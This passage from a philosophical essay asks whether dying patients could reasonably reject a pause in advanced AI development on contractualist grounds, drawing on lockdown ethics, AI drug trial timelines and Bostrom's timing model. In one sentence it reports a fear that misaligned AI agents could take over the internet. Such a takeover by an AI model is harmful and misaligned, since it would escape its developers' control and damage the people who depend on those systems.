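None of the million patients loses more than two percentage points either, so the complaint that made their case so strong does not seem to belong to any particular patient. An ex post contractualist can reply that the person who dies will be a real person with her own life to lose, and that we do not yet know who she is. Francis answers that Bill might also turn out to be unlucky when he is alone in the lottery, and we do not think this gives him a strong complaint. Francis seems right at least that a patient who argues from outcomes has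 to explain why her complaint grows when other patients join her.

The woman whose chance of survival falls from 80% to nothing has a strong complaint on either method, so she doesn't need the argument from outcomes. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, a companion chapter to her paper, Curran considers policies that would bring human progress forward by about five years, and thinks each person would probably gain only slightly from them. By the same reasoning, most people would lose little from a pause and have hardly any complaint about the delay itself, except those who will die before the delayed benefits arrive.

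### Volcanoes and earthquakes

Curran also tests her argument against a case where it seems to give the wrong answer. A volcano above a city of ten million people has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing them all. The government can remove the danger with an expensive engineering project, or it can spend the money on curing Donald, who will otherwise die of an illness. The project would save 5,000 lives on average. But because the citizens' risks are correlated, each citizen's complaint has only 0.05% of its full strength, and under both versions of contractualism the government should cure Donald.

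Most of us think governments should protect cities from volcanoes even when this leaves less money for the sick. Curran accepts this and calls her own result "a hard bullet for the contractualist to bite". If her result stands, the argument for Arthur's ten patients may be better evidence against contractualism than against AI security research.

She suggests that ex post contractualists could judge whole programmes instead of single projects. One ticket in a large lottery will almost certainly win nothing, but someone with a ticket in each of many lotteries can expect to win something. Likewise, a government that protects many towns from floods, earthquakes and eruptions can expect to save lives. The people it expects to save then have complaints close to full strength, which no single project would have given them.

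Curran sees two difficulties with this. First, a programme with a 70% chance of saving lives seems well worth having, yet a complaint at 70% of full strength is still weaker than Donald's. Second, a government could justify a useless project by adding it to a programme that was already good enough.

She doubts that the reply works for efforts to prevent catastrophes in the far future, because each lowers the risk so little that we would need an impractical number of them. A pause that lowers the risk by five percentage points avoids that problem, but human extinction could happen only once, whereas floods threaten different towns in different years and so give a government many chances to save someone. If the chance of extinction is 50%, all our safety measures together, including a pause, can lower it by at most 50 points. The complaints in favour of these measures could therefore never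 exceed half strength, and a patient who was certain to die without AI's help, and almost certain to live with it, would still have a stronger complaint.

Curran's other reply concerns the source of the uncertainty. Engineers know that earthquake-resistant buildings save lives when an earthquake strikes. They are unsure only whether one will strike, and the chance rises over a longer period. With far-future projects, we are unsure whether the project itself will achieve anything, and considering a longer period does not reduce that uncertainty. A pause falls between the two. Its supporters think the danger is quite likely to arrive, unlike engineers preparing for a rare earthquake. But they cannot be nearly as sure that two extra years would prevent the danger as engineers are that a well-designed building will stay up.

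### The gun and the box

All of this assumes that ex post contractualists give a possible death less weight the less likely it is. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, uses the stricter version, on which a possible death counts in full however unlikely it is. This might seem to help the possible victims of a catastrophe. But Zameska also gives a reason for sometimes putting one group of people before another, and patients might hope that this reason favors them.

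Suppose you have to do one of two things. In Gun, you point a revolver at the person in front of you and pull the trigger once. One of its six chambers holds a bullet, and you don't know which. In Box, you press a button that destroys an opaque box, and there is a one in six chance that someone is inside. Either way, you have a one in six chance of killing someone. If equal expected losses should be treated alike, a principle Steuwer discusses, you might as well toss a coin to decide.

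Zameska argues that you must destroy the box, because a standpoint that nobody occupies has no moral weight. Contractualists care about being able to justify themselves to actual people, and use standpoints such as "the person in the box" only because they often do not know who those people are. Zameska calls a standpoint definite if we are certain that at least one actual person occupies it, as with the person facing the gun, and indefinite if we are not, as with the person in the box.

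If the box is full, you can justify either choice, because two people have equally strong reasons and you can spare only one of them. If it is empty, you can still justify destroying it, but you could not justify firing the gun, because you would have put a real person in danger for the sake of someone who does not exist. Destroying the box is therefore justifiable whether or not someone is inside. Zameska concludes that when the possible harms are equal, people in definite standpoints take priority.

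The priority still holds even if the box has a one in six chance of containing a hundred people. Zameska admits this seems implausible, but blames the contractualist ban on adding up complaints, which leads to similar results when no risk is involved.

A more serious worry is that Scanlon's test applies to principles, not to single choices. Over many such choices, a principle of always destroying the box would kill about as many people as a principle of tossing a coin, so neither seems easier to reject. Zameska replies that only the coin-tossing principle will sometimes require you to do something you cannot justify to the person in front of you. This reply is not wholly convincing, because if people followed either principle often enough, some of the boxes would certainly contain someone. The objections of the people in those boxes would then count too, and they would have good reason to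 reject a principle under which only people in boxes died.

Even if we accept Zameska's argument, it does not give patients priority over other living people. In Gun, we know that the person exists but not whether they will die. The same is true of the dying woman and of the eight billion people whom an AI catastrophe might kill, and all of them occupy definite standpoints. Since the strict version does not discount, her death and the death of a healthy person of twenty both count in full. The younger person has more years to lose and so would have the stronger complaint, however little the pause lowered the risk. We might have expected this verdict from the ex post version at the start, but it depends on refusing to discount, and anyone who refuses also has to leave the migraine untreated.

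The patients' defenders cannot rely on the priority of definite standpoints if they describe those standpoints in a way that removes the reason for it. They could compare "the patient who dies because of the pause" with "the person who dies in an AI catastrophe". Somebody will almost certainly occupy the first standpoint, whereas perhaps nobody will ever occupy the second, so the patient would take priority. But if we describe Gun in the same way, "the person whom the bullet kills" is also a standpoint that probably nobody will occupy. Gun and Box would then be alike, and Zameska would have no reason to prefer one to the other.

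The argument does help patients against people who may never exist. Someone who might live 300 years from now is like the person in the box, since we do not know that any such person will exist. Zameska would even accept a large risk to one person who may not exist to avoid a small risk to many people who certainly do. On this view, if the harms on each side were equal, a government could not ask the dying woman to give up even a modest chance of a cure purely for distant generations.

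Zameska also suggests, without developing the idea, that ex post contractualists might discount a complaint by the chance that no one occupies its standpoint, but not by the chance that the person who occupies it escapes harm. The complaint in Box would shrink to one sixth of its strength, and the complaint in Gun would stay whole. Applied to a pause, this would weaken the complaints of people in the distant future but leave those of the dying woman and her healthy neighbours at full strength.

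## The case that patients could not reasonably reject a pause

Supporters of a pause can make their case without appealing to distant generations. Suppose a healthy ten-year-old girl lives next door to the dying woman. If companies develop AI at full speed and it ends in catastrophe, the girl will lose about seventy years of life, and her father will die too. Both are alive now and can object on their own behalf, so their objections avoid the weakness of those made for people who may never exist.

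The girl's objection depends on the danger arriving within her lifetime. Amodei thinks serious damage could come much sooner. He fears that within six to twelve months, a swarm of AI agents more capable than the OpenAI agents, but with aims as far from their developers' intentions, could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His forecast is about money, not deaths, so it is better evidence that the danger is near than that it would kill everyone.

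In the second essay, Amodei argues that the odds of an AI disaster depend on how companies build AI and how societies govern it, rather than being fixed. This helps the girl's case, because other people are then choosing how much risk she runs. Endörfer cites a rule from the philosopher Yunmeng Cai, under which people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit is available at a lower one. The girl will probably still be alive when a delayed cure arrives, so a pause offers her much the same benefits at less risk, and she can reject full speed. A pause does not offer the dying woman the same benefits, because a cure that comes after her death does not help her. The girl therefore has a good complaint under Cai's rule, but the rule does not show that her complaint is stronger than the woman's.

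Some philosophers also hold that imposing a risk of death on someone is worse than withholding a cure from them. On their view, the girl could have the stronger complaint even if she and the woman stood to lose the same amount.

### Death against death

On the strict ex post version that Zameska uses, the girl's death and the woman's both count in full. If we also treat every death as an equal loss, the two complaints tie. Scanlon argued that the number of people on each side may then break the tie.

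The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the problem with a case drawn from the philosopher John Taurek. The tide has trapped five swimmers on one rock and a sixth on another. A lifeguard has time to reach only one rock, and anyone she leaves behind will drown. None of the five can complain that four others will also die, because those deaths do not happen to him, so all six complaints are equally strong. According to *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one* (Otsuka 2000), Taurek thinks we should toss a coin, because we show people equal concern and respect only if we give each of them the same chance of survival.

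Scanlon starts with one swimmer on each of two rocks, when the lifeguard may save either. A third swimmer then joins one of them. If the lifeguard may still choose either rock, the newcomer can object that her principle gives his life no weight, because his presence makes no difference to what she has to do. The first two claims balance each other, so his must at least be able to break the tie. Scanlon thinks the lone swimmer cannot call this unfair, since the lifeguard has already taken full account of the reason to save him. Scanlon rejects a weighted lottery, which gives larger groups better odds, on the same ground.

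Endörfer shows how ex post contractualists can use this argument for risky activities. Suppose we expect speeding ambulances to run over and kill one person, but expect two patients to die if ambulances must obey ordinary traffic rules. The pedestrian's death balances one patient's death, and the other patient's death gives us reason to let ambulances speed. Supporters of a pause could make the same argument with far larger numbers. In the earlier illustration, about 20,000 patients would die because of the pause, whereas a catastrophe could kill eight billion people, including the patients.

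*What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek* (Doggett 2009) disputes Scanlon's argument. In its example, we have enough medicine to save either Alan, who needs all of it, or both Bob and Christine, who need half each. Doggett argues that even if we may save either side, Christine makes a difference, because if we save Bob, we now have to save her too. On Scanlon's own view, a fourth person, Diane, would make the same kind of difference. If she joined Bob and Christine, we would have to save her too, but she wouldn't change which side we have to choose.

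Doggett also asks what it means for reasons to balance. If the reasons to save Alan and Bob cancel out, only the reason to save Christine is left. But we still seem to have a reason to save Bob, and it is hard to see how Christine's arrival could have removed it. If the reasons to save Bob and Christine instead add up, smaller losses should add up too. Suppose we have enough medicine to save either Fred's life or both George's life and Helga's finger. If reasons add up, we must save George, yet it seems that we may still save Fred. Someone might reply that only large losses count, but Doggett doubts that we can say how large without first deciding which answers we want.

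Contractualists face a further difficulty of their own. Christine's claim, compared with Alan's, only ties with it, just as Bob's does. Her claim breaks the tie only when combined with Bob's, and that looks like the complaint of a group, which contractualists are not supposed to allow.

Other philosophers have tried to justify Scanlon's conclusion differently. Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, thinks that Scanlon's solution fails but that another justification can still start from individuals. Henning, in *Numbers without aggregation*, argues that everyone with something at stake has a claim to a say in the rescue. He uses this to defend saving the greater number without adding up people's interests.

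Scanlon tried to prove that we must save the many, but supporters of a pause have to show only that a government may pause. Doggett believes that we may save either the few or the many, and if so, a government may pause or decline to. The patients would have grounds to reject the pause only if we had to give both sides an equal chance. Doggett does not read Taurek as requiring this, but a contractualist who gives up Scanlon's argument may have to accept the requirement, since a coin toss is the only procedure that guarantees everyone at least a 50% chance. A weighted lottery would hardly help the patients, because with 20,000 tickets against eight billion they would win about once in 400,000 draws.

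The weaker part of the argument is its claim that the complaints tie, which holds only if we don't discount harms that might not happen. Endörfer allows that ex post contractualists might discount a harm unless it is almost certain that someone will suffer it. If they do, the patients may again have the stronger complaint, and there would be no tie to break by comparing numbers.

### A principle for a whole lifetime

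So far we have compared the girl and the woman on the day the government decides, but people live under a principle for much longer. The philosopher Aaron James, whom Endörfer discusses, defends the traffic exemption for ambulances without counting deaths. He argues that the exemption slightly increases everyone's risk of being run over, but each of us has a good chance of needing an ambulance one day.

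The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example about driving. Bob benefits all his life from living in a city where people drive, until a careful driver kills him in an accident that is nobody's fault. He would have done better under a ban on driving. Yet if we had asked him in advance, he might well have agreed that the benefits he was almost certain to enjoy outweighed a very small risk of death.

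We could defend a principle permitting temporary halts to dangerous technology in the same way. Over eighty years, a person will see many new technologies and will be healthy during most of the halts. Some people will have the bad luck to be dying during a halt, as Bob had to meet that driver, but the principle will have protected them for the rest of their lives.

This works only if the principle is broad. The woman has gained little from a rule about advanced AI alone, because the danger is so new. But if the rule also lets governments ground unsafe aircraft and suspend dangerous drugs, it has protected her since she was born. The encyclopedia suggests a similar reply to Jeb, the farmer in the air travel case. He gets nothing from aeroplanes, but he benefits from a society in which people may pursue their own goals, even when some of those goals put others at slight risk. AI developers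 could make the same appeal, but they would have to show that the risk from AI is slight.

*Nonconsequentialist Precaution* (Morgan-Knapp, 2015) uses an ex ante form of contractualism to argue for a stricter principle, that regulators should permit a socially beneficial but risky activity only if no one can expect to be worse off because of it. Regulators can meet this standard by requiring strict safety measures or by sharing some of the benefits with those who would otherwise lose. The girl could use this principle to demand a pause until AI is safe enough to leave her better off. The woman might ask why people should have a veto when a risky activity makes them worse off, but not when a ban does.

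She could also fall back on Frick's decomposition test, which considers only her present prospects. Asking what she would have chosen before she knew she was ill comes close to the method of the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined people choosing principles of justice behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they were. Scanlon's theory has no such veil, so people who object to a principle know their own circumstances, and the woman knows that she is dying.

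Supporters can reply that the woman would still benefit from the principle. Like White with the organ, she cannot consider only what she would gain by breaking it. But White expects to keep his organs for years, whereas the principle could protect the woman for only eighteen months. The argument from a whole lifetime is therefore strong against someone who might fall ill, but much weaker against someone who is already ill.

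### Cancer patients in lockdown

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments kept people at home to reduce a deadly risk, but the restrictions threatened to cause other deaths by delaying cancer diagnoses. *Costa, cancer and coronavirus* (John and Curran, 2021) applied contractualism to this conflict and is the nearest applied precedent for a pause. Emma Curran, who co-wrote the paper, later wrote about Arthur's ten patients.

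John and Curran begin by rejecting cost-benefit analysis, partly because it ignores the difference between vectors, who spread a disease, and victims, who suffer from it. A law forcing all women between 50 and 70 to have a mammogram every two years would seem wrong even if its total benefits exceeded its costs, because a woman who stays away endangers nobody else. A student who goes out during a pandemic does endanger others, so we may restrict him in self-defence, much as we may restrain someone who is waving a knife. Since anyone might carry the virus, John and Curran start from a strict lockdown of everyone, then ask who has a strong enough complaint to justify loosening it.

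Schoolchildren, for example, lose a great deal from lockdown and have little to fear from the virus. They might propose that everyone except schoolchildren stay at home. We then weigh their complaint about the full lockdown against the strongest complaint anyone else has about exempting them. If the children's complaint is stronger, schools should reopen. Students in a city with few infections might be allowed out while students elsewhere stay in, because other people in that city would have a weaker complaint about the exemption.

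The cancer patients' case is harder, because lives are at stake on both sides. An older person has a complaint against lifting the lockdown, and someone with undiagnosed cancer has a complaint against keeping it. If the two risks are about equal, John and Curran choose the policy that burdens fewer people. If the risks differ but are comparable, they accept a form of partial aggregation. In their invented example, lifting the lockdown would give a million older people a complaint of strength 0.4, and keeping it would give 500,000 potential cancer patients a complaint of strength 0.7. The totals are 400,000 and 350,000, so the lockdown should continue, even though each potential cancer patient has a stronger complaint than any older person.

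John and Curran judge complaints by people's prospects, so how the danger is spread also matters. Patients' complaints may count against those of people at risk from the virus if a few patients each lose a large chance of early diagnosis, but may be too weak to count at all if a great many each lose a tiny chance, even when the same number will die. On this method, a government may keep a protective measure in place although some patients will die because of it. Supporters of a pause want to defend the same kind of policy. John and Curran do not claim to have settled when schools should reopen or whether any particular lockdown was right.

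The comparison with a pandemic is less exact about who creates the danger. A cancer patient may infect other people in a pandemic, but the dying woman threatens nobody. The companies building the most capable AI systems create the danger, so self-defence is a reason to restrict them, not to make her suffer. Still, if they can produce her cure in time only by endangering everyone else, it is hard to see how she could be entitled to have them continue.

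John and Curran's starting point also seems too strict. Colds are contagious, but few of us would presume in favour of a lockdown every winter until someone showed it was unjustified. If we treated AI this way, every new model would be banned by default. A pause is easier to defend if its supporters first show that the danger is serious.

Officials would also have to decide how to group the patients. John and Curran compare typical members of groups, and accept that the result may depend on how people are grouped. If officials put all dying patients in one group, a pause might lower the typical patient's chance of survival by two percentage points. If they put patients whose cure is only months away in a separate group, it might lower each of those patients' chances by eighty points.

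John and Curran would again ask who could complain about how officials had drawn the groups. They think people would have strong complaints if officials ignored ethnicity, given the history of racism, but much weaker ones if officials overlooked a group who shared some genetic mutation. Patients with rare genetic diseases would have a far better complaint against being overlooked in a pause, because a mutation could determine whether a patient's cure is close, whereas it may make little difference to how lockdown affects someone.

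### The value of choice

Kugelberg (2021), in *Values for victims and vectors of disease*, largely agrees with John and Curran but thinks they left out Scanlon's account of the value of choice. Scanlon's verdict on Curious and the hazardous waste is based on that account. He distinguished three kinds of reason for wanting what happens to us to depend on our own choices. Choosing for ourselves often makes us more likely to get what we want (instrumental value). Our choices shape our lives and express what we care about (representative value). And when adults normally make a certain choice for themselves, taking it away marks them as immature or incompetent (symbolic value).

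Kugelberg thinks the best contractualist objections to lockdown appeal to these values. They probably fail against a reasonable, short lockdown in a fairly well-run democracy, but only if the government has done enough to protect people from the harm the lockdown itself does. The most important question is therefore what economic, social and psychological support comes with the lockdown.

The dying woman could object to a pause in all three ways. She might be more likely to survive if she could try whatever AI researchers came up with. How she spends her last eighteen months, and whether she risks them on an untested drug, expresses what matters to her. Adults also normally decide for themselves which treatments to accept. She cannot claim that the choice to develop dangerous AI is hers alone, because it puts the girl next door at risk. But Kugelberg notes that a restriction is harder to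 justify when it also stops people from doing things that are normally innocent. Using AI to study proteins or design a drug may be one such activity.

### Designing a pause that is harder to reject

Under Cai's rule, the woman can reject a harsher pause if a gentler one would protect the girl almost as well, because the government could avoid much of the burden on her without adding much to anyone else's. This applies most clearly to specialised medical AI. If a model that predicts the shapes of proteins cannot escape human control, stopping work on it harms patients without protecting anyone. Ralston's proposal would let such work continue.

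With that exemption, the woman could complain only about losing the help that more general AI systems would have added. That loss may still be large if those systems would speed up every stage of medical research. Companies would also have an incentive to describe a general system as a medical one, so someone would have to check what each system could do. Widening the exemption would reduce what patients lose, but it would also give the girl less protection.

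The government could also give dying patients faster access to experimental treatments. If the pause lowered the woman's chance of survival by two percentage points and early access raised it by one, her complaint against the whole policy would be half as strong. Unlike the development of dangerous AI, an experimental drug mainly puts the person who takes it at risk, so her choice should carry more weight. She might answer that she was entitled to early access anyway, in which case the government could not count it as compensation for the pause.

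Compensation is less straightforward. Endörfer argues that ex ante contractualists cannot explain why we owe victims full compensation, and compares two offers to the people under the flight path. We could promise $500,000, enough to make up for a lost arm, to anyone who was hurt, or we could give everyone 50 cents in advance and nothing afterwards. At odds of one in a million, both offers are worth 50 cents to each person before any accident. If we raise the advance payment to a dollar, anyone who cares only about expected value should prefer it. Ex ante contractualists look only at prospects, so they cannot say that Jeb could reasonably have rejected the dollar, even if it is all he ever gets for his arm.

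Endörfer thinks a general duty to help injured people would not fill the gap. If the duty is worth as much to Jeb as $500,000, then ex post contractualists can permit flying too, and the ex ante view loses one of its main advantages, that it forbids less. If the duty covers only emergency care, Jeb is still far worse off than he needed to be. Appealing to people's fear of being left with nothing after an injury doesn't help either, because a slightly larger advance payment would make up for the fear.

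Patients could not benefit from compensation paid after they died. Endörfer counts death as a harm that no payment can compensate for, and in most cases nobody could tell whether a patient had died because of the pause or would have died anyway. The government would therefore have to help patients while they were alive, for instance by paying for their care or replacing lost income. Ex ante contractualists can explain such compensation, since it improves every patient's prospects. But it would do little to reduce the complaint of someone who had lost a good chance of living thirty more years.

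Payment does not make every risk acceptable, either. In another of Endörfer's examples, someone aims a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at another person's legs, pulls the trigger, and pays in full for any injury. This is wrong however much he pays, because people can object to being treated that way. A patient could raise a similar objection if officials thought that paying dying people made it acceptable to ignore them.

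How long a pause lasts may matter more to patients than any of these measures. John and Curran say that lockdown "cannot be a permanent policy option". People hoped to end it through vaccination, and a pause would need a comparable way out. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when AI models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers, but that researchers could use the extra time well with today's models. A fixed two-year pause with a serious programme of safety research would therefore be much harder to reject than an open-ended one.

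But two years may not be enough. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls for an immediate pause followed by negotiations over an international slowdown, and thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risk very small. If Lifland is right, a short pause would do less for the girl than its supporters hope, and a long one would also harm patients who now have five or ten years to live.

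A short pause might not stay short, either. Writing on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that rapid progress depends on investment momentum, which would be hard to restart once lost. A government can set the date when companies may resume work, but it cannot guarantee that investors will still want to fund it. It should therefore count the likely delay after the pause as part of what it asks of patients. If it later wants to extend the pause, it will have to justify the extension to the people dying then, and others' acceptance of the first two years will not be enough.

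## How much a pause would cost a dying patient

The woman with eighteen months to live would probably die within two years even without a pause, so under a pause she would lose only the extra chance of a cure that continued AI development would give her. That extra chance is large only if new AI systems would find an effective treatment that other research would not, and if the treatment would reach her before she dies.

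### AI-designed drugs in clinical trials

By October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. Three candidates have reached the last phase of trials or beyond.

| Drug | Disease | Stage in November 2026 | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Plaque psoriasis | FDA review | Decision in early 2027 |
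| Rentosertib | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs | Phase 3, with about 320 patients | Main results around October 2029 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Two Phase 3 trials, each planned for 786 people | Main results in late 2028 or early 2029 |

Zasocitinib is the closest to approval, and pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026) gives mid-March as the likely date. In two large trials, about 70% of patients who took it had clear or almost clear skin after sixteen weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on a placebo. But psoriasis rarely kills, and people dispute whether AI deserves the credit. Nimbus, which discovered the drug, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations. Its head of research told an interviewer that "first AI-approved drug" is "not the term I would use".

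Rentosertib is more relevant to dying patients because it targets pulmonary fibrosis, which is usually fatal. Researchers used generative AI both to identify the protein the drug acts on and to design the molecule. In a trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres over twelve weeks among those on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres among those on a placebo. This is encouraging, but the trial was too small and short to show that the drug helps people live longer.

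Bilodeau (2026) reports in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that few AI-discovered drugs have reached trials. Those that have tend to do better than traditional drugs in Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, but they may lose this advantage in later phases. One failed treatment, for the fatal nerve disease ALS, never got past an early trial.

This record is a poor guide to whether the next AI models could find cures, because Nimbus identified zasocitinib with the methods of 2020 and AI has improved a lot since. But the 2026 trials do show how long a promising molecule takes to become a medicine.

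### From a discovery to a patient

The FDA's general figures, which AIAIAI.FYI lists, give the length of each phase and the share of drugs that go on to the next stage:

- Phase 1 lasts several months, and about 70% of drugs go on.
- Phase 2 lasts from several months to two years, and about 33% go on.
- Phase 3 lasts from one to four years, and 25% to 30% go on.

Together, these shares mean that only about 6% or 7% of the drugs that enter Phase 1 get through Phase 3. Even the fastest drugs need about a year and a half to two years for the three phases. The FDA then reviews the results, which will take about six months for zasocitinib even with priority review. A drug discovered tomorrow would therefore almost certainly go on sale after the woman's death. Bilodeau puts the whole process, including the research before any trial, at up to fifteen years.

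A dying patient might get a drug sooner by joining a trial, though she could get a placebo, and most drugs in trials fail. The quickest route would be for AI to discover that an existing medicine works against her disease, since doctors could then prescribe it almost at once. This possibility is probably the best reason to think a pause could leave her worse off.

A pause on developing more capable AI would not stop trials already under way, such as rentosertib's, so a patient whom that drug would save would lose nothing. Medical researchers could also go on using the AI models they already have, so the pause would delay only the cures that need newer models.

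Many of the people who die because of this delay would die long after the pause ends. Zasocitinib will have taken about seven years to get from discovery to an FDA decision. At that speed, a drug that a new model would discover in 2027 would reach patients in 2034, and a two-year pause would delay it until 2036. The people who lose most are those who will die between 2034 and 2036 of the disease it treats. Many of them are healthy today. Unlike the woman, they could also lose years of life if an AI catastrophe happens before 2034, so they have more to gain from a pause than she does.

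The AI companies' forecasts are much more hopeful. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom describes Amodei's vision of AI compressing a century of scientific progress into a decade. At that rate, the woman's eighteen months would contain fifteen years of ordinary progress, which is how long the slowest drugs now take from start to finish. But the acceleration would have to begin now and apply to trials as well as laboratory work.

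Trials are slow partly because many diseases progress slowly. Patients in the rentosertib trial take the drug or a placebo for a year so that doctors can see what happens to their lungs. One of the trial's lead investigators expects approval three to four years after the start of Phase 3 if all goes well. More capable AI might still save time by picking better drug candidates, so that fewer fail, or by predicting a drug's effects well enough for regulators to accept smaller trials.

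If trials take as long as they do now, a pause could reduce the chance of survival from 80% to zero for only very few patients.

### Bostrom's surgery analogy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the most detailed case that delaying AI would lead to deaths. It asks when AI far more capable than people should arrive if we consider only the interests of those alive today. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. At that rate, about 124 million people would die during a two-year pause, though AI could have saved only some of them.

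Critics often compare developing superintelligence to Russian roulette, while Bostrom compares it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. A patient with severe heart disease might die on the operating table, but without an operation she has only months to live. If she waits, surgeons may find a safer method, but she may die before they do.

Bostrom's simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy twenty-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

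(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%.

This threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%. The calculation is also of little use for judging a two-year pause, because it only compares launching now with never launching.

A fuller version of the model allows for delay. Until the launch, people die at a rate of m₀ = 1/40 a year, and after a successful launch at m₁ = 1/1,400. The risk of catastrophe starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r as safety research advances. If the launch comes after t years, the average person can expect to live for another

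(1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁ years.

The part before the plus sign counts the years people live while they wait. The rest counts the years after the launch, which people get only if they survive both the wait and the launch.

Suppose a two-year pause cut the risk from 10% to 5%. By this formula, the average person could expect to live 1,260 more years with a launch now and 1,267 with a launch after the pause. The pause would be slightly better, and a delay of about fifteen months would be better still. Bostrom generally favours long waits only when the initial risk is very high and safety research makes steady but not rapid progress.

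Bostrom would also prefer to pause late, once developers have a system ready but have not yet released it widely, because they could then test that system. The slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

The formula assumes that the death rate drops as soon as a launch succeeds. Yet Bostrom admits that AI just short of human-level general intelligence is unlikely to reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then take time to reach people worldwide. He does not apply the same delay to superintelligence in his models. If its treatments took two years to reach patients, the woman would die even if the launch came today, so a pause would not reduce her chance of survival.

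Bostrom's argument is not contractualist, because it averages life expectancy over everyone alive and so lets large gains for some people make up for the losses of others. In the example above, the pause gives the average person seven more years, but that does not justify the pause to a patient who would have lived without the pause. A contractualist can still use Bostrom's figures to work out what each person stands to lose.

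### Who is worse off

Bostrom recognises that no launch date is best for everyone. People who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose if it goes wrong and are less able to wait until it is safer. If we give extra weight to the interests of the worse off, as prioritarians do, the best date for society also comes sooner.

It is not obvious who counts as worse off. The dying are worse off if we count the years people have left, while the young are if we count only the years already lived. Bostrom thinks the second measure is a mistake. Suppose a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old have a genetic condition that will kill each of them at thirty, and a single dose of medicine would let one of them live to fifty. It seems implausible that the ten-year-old has a stronger claim to it merely because he has lived for less time so far. Bostrom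 finds it more plausible to compare whole lifespans, which makes the two equally badly off. On this view, a patient who will die at forty is much worse off than one who will die at ninety.

Bostrom also considers the "full cup" view, on which about seventy years make a full life and further years add little. If this is right, a seventy-five-year-old patient has hardly any complaint against a pause, while a child has a strong complaint against taking risks with AI. He rejects this view, arguing that long lives seem less valuable to us because we associate old age with illness, loneliness and loss of independence, which advanced AI might prevent.

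Many old people badly want more time, even in present conditions. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty or over in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Contractualists therefore have good reason not to dismiss older patients' complaints, though a child may still have many more years to lose.

### Replies to Bostrom

Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among his main influences on AI, finds the argument reckless. He objects that it leaves out future generations, much of what living people care about, and the question of consent. He thinks most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance of living to a thousand.

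The objection about people's concern for others is the most useful to a contractualist. The dying woman may want her daughter to grow up safely even more than she wants a small chance of a cure, and this counts as her own reason to want a pause. Bostrom replies in the paper that such concerns roughly cancel out, since children also want their parents to live. Even if they do on average, contractualists compare individuals, and a mother with little hope of a cure could have more reason to want a pause than to reject it.

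Haggstrom thinks superintelligence should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He doesn't demand everyone's consent, which would amount to a ban. For a contractualist, neither majority support nor a poll of patients would settle whether people dying of disease could reasonably reject a pause.

Using the model to decide what we may do to people raises another problem. Bostrom notes that we can treat the chance of extinction as the expected share of the population that dies. The formula therefore gives the same answer for a 10% chance that everyone dies as for the certain death of a random 10%. Ex post contractualists who discount would judge these very differently, as they do Steuwer's Gas and Wheel cases. Bostrom claims only that launching would raise life expectancy, and says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

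The model also leaves open how likely we are to get cures without superintelligence, and Bostrom accepts that this could change the answer. If we became confident that other research would reduce age-related decline by 90% within five years, a fifty-year wait for superintelligence might lead to fewer deaths than a ten-year wait would now. Similarly, the more likely a patient is to get a cure from ordinary research or existing AI, the less she loses from a pause.

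### Estimates of the risk

The complaints of healthy people depend on how likely a catastrophe is without a pause and how likely it is with one. Experts disagree widely about the chance without a pause. Irving's estimate was about 50%. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book Bostrom answers, regard disaster as almost certain, while sceptics think it very unlikely. Bostrom tries values from 1% to 99%, but only to see how the results change. He thinks it far from certain that everyone would die even if people lost control of a superintelligence.

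The effect of a pause is even harder to estimate. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, while Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Both could be right. If a 50% risk halved every two years, a two-year pause would reduce it to 25%, but reaching 1% would take about nine more years.

If safety research progresses steadily, as Bostrom assumes, its pace determines how much a pause of a given length reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 10%. If research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, the risk after two years is still about 9%. If it removes 20% a year, the risk falls to 6.4%. Halving the risk in two years requires removing about 29% a year. Anyone who expects a short pause to reduce the risk substantially must therefore expect safety research to progress very quickly.

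A pause might also increase the risk. Bostrom warns that AI development could move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances in a dangerous leap when it ends. If a pause did increase the risk, the woman's healthy neighbours would have reason to reject it too.

### A worked comparison

Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 10% without a pause and 5% with one. Let c be the chance that a cure reaches the patient in time if there is neither a pause nor a catastrophe. We assume that a pause would reduce this chance to zero, and that a catastrophe would happen before she could benefit from a cure. We also ignore the few months of life she might lose in a catastrophe.

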